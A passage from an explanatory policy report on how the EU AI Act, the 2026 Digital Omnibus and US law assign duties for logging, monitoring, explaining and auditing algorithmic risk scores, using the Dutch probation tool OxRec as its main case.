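The pause also allows the organisations to measure how much the score influenced workers' judgements, which the 78% agreement rate does not show. They could have someone else calculate the corrected score for a sample of cases from these months, then compare it with the category each worker chose without seeing the score. If agreement fell from 78% to 50%, for example, that would suggest the score had influenced many judgements.

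### Whether OxRec is an AI system

The organisations and the Inspectorate also disagree about whether the EU's AI Act applies to OxRec. The Act covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions. The organisations argued that OxRec does not qualify because it does not keep learning. The Inspectorate replied that, under the Act's definition, a system can adapt after its launch but does not have to, and that OxRec's weights came from machine learning on the Swedish prisoners' records.

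On that view, OxRec is a high-risk system, and most of the duties would apply to it from August 2030. The Act bans software that predicts offending solely by profiling people, but the Inspectorate considers OxRec exempt from the ban because a probation worker makes the final assessment. The worker's independence from the score therefore matters legally as well as practically.

Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, find the Inspectorate's reasoning persuasive at first sight but not conclusive. They agree that a system need not keep learning. Their main doubt is that, in a Cox regression, people decide which characteristics to include and how they combine, and the computer only estimates the weights. A neural network can also pick out combinations that nobody specified, such as young people with many convictions forming a separate risk group. But this difference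 doesn't clearly separate machine learning from other methods, because experts routinely call some equally simple methods machine learning, including one common in spam filters.

They also question why the Inspectorate excluded the three scores for sexual offences. The Inspectorate reasoned that people had devised the scores' rules, but those rules also rest on statistical research. The Act's exception seems meant for simpler programs, such as a database that sorts customers by what they bought.

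A broad definition could bring ordinary statistics in education, lending and medicine under the Act, while a narrow one could leave out a score that affects whether someone goes to prison, a use the Act expressly lists as high-risk. The European Commission's guidelines favour the broad reading but are not binding, so Bijlsma and colleagues expect that the EU's Court of Justice will have to decide.

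## What the law requires to be recorded, monitored and explained

If OxRec is a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act, its providers and deployers will have separate duties. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, defines a provider as whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is a body that uses the system under its own authority, such as a hospital or a probation service. One organisation can be both. The United States has no general law of this kind, so the duties there depend on whether the software is a medical device, an insurer's tool or a score for courts.

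### Dates after the 2026 Omnibus

The duties for many high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, came into force less than a week earlier and postponed most of these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The National Law Review places law enforcement systems in the first group below and medical devices in the second.

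| Date | Systems covered | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Uses that the Act lists as high-risk in its Annex III | A reoffending score |
| 2 August 2028 | AI in products that need an outside assessment under the EU safety laws in Annex I | A medical device that detects bleeding on head scans |
| 2 August 2030 | Systems for public authorities that were already in use before the date for their group | OxRec, on the Inspectorate's reading |

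For other systems already in use, the Act's high-risk rules apply only if the design changes significantly after the date for their group. A supplier that lawfully sells even one copy before that date can keep selling the same model unchanged without meeting the new requirements. A model sold only to private hospitals could therefore stay outside these rules indefinitely, although medical device law might still cover it.

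This gives suppliers a reason to leave an old model unchanged, even though the models at the veterans' hospitals needed recalibration as they aged. The Omnibus's explanation of the rule does not specify whether recalibration counts as a significant change.

The European Union did not postpone the articles on monitoring after sale, incident reports and explanations, which have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But they cover only high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk start on the later dates, so the articles will probably have little effect until then.

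The Act may also impose fewer requirements on medical devices. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where existing product law gives equal protection, and it can limit the Act's requirements there, including those on logs and human oversight.

### From the log to the incident report

Suppose a probation service in an EU country scores a man in 2031, when all these dates have passed. Under *Article 12* of the Act (European Commission), the provider must build the software so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* lists the required purposes of the logs: identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its use. The log might contain the man's answers, the software version and the score. These purposes don't clearly require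 a record of why the probation worker agreed with the score, which the reviewability framework would include.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the probation service, as deployer, must assign people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support to oversee the system. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that an organisational chart does not prove this. It calls for a named reviewer, the power to decide, a trigger for stepping in, a route for escalating problems, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

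The service must also monitor the system, following the provider's instructions for use. If the service has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when staff follow those instructions, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the national regulator without undue delay. The seven months between the Inspectorate's warning about OxRec and the pause in its use would be hard to defend under this rule. But if the instructions don't mention calibration, a service could still argue that it had no duty to check calibration.

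Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, but the only figure it gives is a minimum of six months. OxRec predicts reoffending within two years, so a service that deleted its logs after six months could not check those predictions once the two years had passed. The requirement that the period suit the system's purpose is a good argument for keeping the logs longer.

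The provider has to run its own monitoring under a written plan. The Act defines this monitoring as collecting and reviewing experience with the system to spot any need for corrective action. The definition doesn't specify a measure, such as calibration, or a level at which to raise an alarm. The Commission could originally impose a standard template for the plan. The European Union removed that power and instead required guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first group's duties begin. A provider also depends on its customers for data on outcomes. For example, a software company needs the probation service to tell it who reoffended.

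Providers must report serious incidents separately. These include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, if the system caused them directly or indirectly. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, the provider must immediately notify the regulator in the country where the incident happened, within 15 days of learning of it at the latest. Some urgent cases have a two-day limit. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the regulator then has seven days to take appropriate measures. The article also narrows the reporting duty for providers that already have equivalent duties under other EU laws.

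The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes these reports as an early warning system. They are better at catching sudden failures than gradual ones. If a reoffending score overestimates everyone's risk by five percentage points, no single case looks like an incident, and the provider may have nothing to report for years.

| Record | Who must produce or keep it | Who can see it under the Act |
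|---|---|---|
| Automatic logs | Provider builds the function; deployer keeps the logs it controls | Regulator |
| Evidence of human oversight | Deployer | Regulator |
| Monitoring plan | Provider | Regulator |
| Serious incident report | Provider, often after a warning from the deployer | Regulator |
| Notice that a system in Annex III was used | Deployer | The person concerned |
| Explanation of a decision | Deployer | The person concerned, on request |

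Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also get records they need for their work. Under the Omnibus they ask the regulator, which must obtain the records from the provider or deployer if necessary. They keep any power other laws give them to ask the provider or deployer directly. None of these articles gives the man himself a right to the logs or the monitoring plan.

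### What an explanation must contain

The man has a right to an explanation if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and he considers that it harms his health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 86* requires the deployer to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. EU or national law can make exceptions. The right covers only systems in Annex III, so it would not help a patient whose scan a medical device misread.

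Other rights in EU law also take precedence over the AI Act's right to an explanation. AlgoSoc considers the main one to be the right to an explanation under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions made solely by automated means. The AI Act's right should therefore matter most where a person makes the final decision.

*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must allow people to challenge decisions effectively. This standard is more demanding than the wording of the article. The probation service could truthfully tell the man that the software rated him high risk, that his drug use and unemployment raised the score, and that a worker agreed. If the software had used the wrong formula, as OxRec did, that explanation would be clear but would not let him discover the error.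 To do that, he would need the answers entered about him and the formula the software should have applied.

### Devices and coverage decisions in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration regulates software that counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that advises clinicians from that category. To be excluded, the software must let clinicians review the basis for its advice so that they do not rely mainly on it. It also must not analyse medical images or signals, so a program that detects bleeding on head scans can't be excluded. A sepsis score is harder to classify, because a nurse may see the number without being able to check how the model reached it. The agency has no authority over scores used by courts and prisons.

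Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a plan for future changes along with a medical device. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them, and can then make them without a new application. Such a plan could cover regular recalibration. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, a change that the provider planned for in its original assessment is generally not a "substantial modification".

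Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused. As in the EU, a slow loss of calibration may never produce a reportable event. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in everyday use.

Insurers' software falls mostly under other regulators, and some states have passed laws on it. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a physician or another qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. The software must account for the patient's own clinical circumstances and may not rely solely on group data. Insurers must periodically review how the software performs and let the state inspect it. A 2025 Texas law goes further and forbids reviewers from using an automated system to make any part of a denial.

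These laws may not protect people in Medicare Advantage plans, because federal Medicare law overrides many state rules, as it did for most of the claims in the Lokken case. The laws also focus on the denial itself. If a predicted length of stay only determined how soon a reviewer looked at the case again, an insurer could argue that a physician had made every decision.

### Who answers for one wrong label

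Suppose the correct risk of reoffending for the man on probation is 44%, which counts as medium. A fault in the software makes it 52%, so the report lists him as high risk. The worker agrees with the label and recommends custody, and a judge orders it. Everyone involved has a duty, but each can plausibly blame someone else.

| | Main duty | Whom they could blame | Record that would test the excuse |
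|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test the software, monitor it and correct faults | The service, for using it on people it was not meant for | Instructions for use, and tests of the installed program |
| Probation service | Train staff, monitor the system and keep logs | The developer, for hidden faults; the worker, for the final judgement | Calibration results by subgroup, and training materials |
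| Probation worker | Judge the individual case | The developer, for the number; managers, for telling staff to trust it | The worker's own estimate, written before seeing the score |
| Regulator | Supervise providers and act on reports | The developer and the service, for reporting nothing | The date and content of the first warning |

The judge could add that the probation report gave no sign of a fault.

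Several of these excuses could be true at once. OxRec's developers published a correct formula and had no part in building the Dutch software that misapplied it. The Act's definition of a provider partly closes this gap in responsibility. A probation service that commissions its own program and puts it into service under its own name may be both provider and deployer, in which case it could not pass the provider's duties to the researchers who devised the formula. If it buys a finished product instead, the duties are split between two organisations, and each needs information the other holds.

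Proving the fault would not prove that the score caused the detention. As with OxRec, the worker and the judge might have made the same decision without the score.

The fairest division is to hold each party responsible for the errors it was best placed to find. The organisation that built the program could have found a wrong formula with a few test cases. The probation service could have found poor calibration, because it can link scores to outcomes. The worker could have noticed a wrong age, or that the man had just found a job, but could hardly be expected to see that a believable 52% should have been 44%. The regulator should have to show that it checked whether the others were doing their part, particularly if it received no reports.

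### Trade secrets and private records

Developers often treat their code and data as trade secrets. In the Lokken case, the court let UnitedHealth Group withhold nH Predict's source code and the data behind it. EU regulators have more access than the public. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces some of the Act. It can order companies whose systems it supervises to give it access to those systems, explain them and preserve data. When the Office finds a breach, it must publish the company's name and the main content of its decision, taking account of confidential information.

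An auditor can check calibration or run an outside monitor like Stanford's even when the code is secret. A hospital or court that can't obtain the code should at least make sure its contract lets it export all scores and give them to an outside auditor.

The logs contain sensitive information about people's health or criminal records. Keeping them for years lets auditors check long-term predictions, but it also increases the risk that staff will misuse them or that someone will steal them. One compromise is to replace names with codes once a case closes and store the key separately, so that an auditor can still link scores to outcomes.

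Checking for discrimination may require even more sensitive data, such as a person's ethnic origin. The European Union had an exception that let providers process such data for this purpose, and has extended it to deployers. They may use the data only if other data would not be enough, and they must restrict access to it, not share it with other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or its retention period ends.

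These conditions protect people, but they make independent checking harder. An outside auditor may have to rely on totals that the organisation calculated itself, and the data may no longer exist when a later auditor needs it. The exception also does not require deployers to look for bias, so a probation service that prefers not to know whether its score works differently for people of different origins can choose not to use the exception.

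### Auditors paid by those they audit

Developers will assess most criminal justice scores themselves before launch, including scores that predict reoffending. Among the uses listed in Annex III, the Act currently involves outside assessment bodies only for biometric systems, such as face recognition.

Outside bodies assess many medical devices. Bodies already approved under device law can also assess the AI in these products, under certain conditions, but must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Manufacturers usually choose and pay their assessor, who may therefore worry that a strict assessment will lose the next contract. Even where the Commission is responsible for the assessment, it entrusts the work to an approved body, and under the Omnibus the provider still pays that body directly.

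Paid reviews can still be unfavourable. The paid reviewers of PATTERN reported serious errors, and the Nairobi study that OpenAI funded reported no clear benefit to patients. But in both cases the organisation under review had some control over what the reviewers examined or how they presented their findings.

It would be safer for the regulator to choose the auditor and set the questions, and for the company to pay a fee to the regulator. The auditor would then have no reason to please the company. The AI Office has some of these powers. It can appoint independent auditors to help it monitor the systems it supervises, and it can recover its enforcement costs from companies that break the rules. But it mainly supervises systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, and this role doesn't cover AI in medical devices, so few of the tools in these cases would benefit.

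### Green's case against relying on human oversight

All these rules give an important role to the person who sees the output. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that this is a mistake. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion and seven required "meaningful" human input.

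His first objection is that people are bad at the task. An organisation can easily satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone approve each output without thinking. Giving that person real discretion may not help either. London police using live face recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. US judges often override risk scores, typically to detain people who would be released based on their scores, and they tend to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

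The seven documents that call for meaningful human input suggest that the person should be able to understand the software, disagree with it and weigh other information. None of them defines "meaningful", and people who are free to disagree with the software still tend to do so in the wrong cases.

His second objection is that if oversight does not work, requiring it makes a faulty tool look safe. The developer and the agency can then blame the front-line worker for any error. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin both accepted risk scores in sentencing because judges kept their discretion. The probation organisations defended OxRec similarly, saying that it did not steer the worker's final assessment.

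Other evidence supports Green's first objection only in part. A few bail judges improved on the algorithm, and pathologists rarely let faulty advice change a correct diagnosis. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child welfare score in Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of its errors. People can sometimes oversee software well, but an agency needs to test whether its own staff do. The AI Act requires overseers to be competent and trained, but Article 26 does not require a deployer to show that they catch errors.

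Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the planned human oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. It would then have to publish this justification, and could use the algorithm only after public review and democratic approval. If a tool violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, the agency should not use it, even with a person in charge.

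This would have put useful pressure on the Dutch probation organisations, which had no evidence that workers could recognise a wrong score. But reviewers would probably have missed the program's faults, which the validation before launch also failed to detect, so approval can't replace checks on the installed software.

If a model would make better decisions than unaided judges, as the New York bail study suggests is possible, each month of the proposed review also leaves people in jail whom the model would have released. An agency could reduce this harm by running the model silently during the review, which would also produce some of the evidence reviewers need.

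### Reasons to keep a human decision-maker

Green does not want governments to leave decisions to software. Officials such as judges and social workers often have to balance conflicting aims, and an algorithm follows its rules even in cases its designers did not expect. A magistrate can excuse a hearing that a defendant missed while in custody, as one did in Texas, but the absence would still count against him in a score. People also tend to find decisions by algorithms less trustworthy and fair, and some feel dehumanised by them.

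A person can also hear an objection, give reasons and change the decision the same day, if they have enough time and authority. Dutch probation workers had to justify only their disagreements with OxRec, which put pressure on them to agree. The service could remove that pressure by asking for a short reason for agreement too.

Siontis, Ren and colleagues (2026) argue in *Physician-Centered Monitoring of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that physicians should have a central role in monitoring as well as in decisions. They say physicians can notice subtle errors and failures in particular settings that automated checks miss, and that hospitals should make reporting these problems part of everyday work. The article is a commentary and does not test how many errors physicians would find.

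Doctors' reports would be most useful for errors visible in a single case, such as an alert that appears only after the doctor has ordered antibiotics. They would be much less likely to reveal that patients assigned a 20% risk have the predicted event only 15% of the time, because no doctor sees enough of those patients to notice. To find both kinds of error, a hospital needs doctors' reports and a calibration check. It also needs someone with the authority to switch the model off when either reveals a serious fault.
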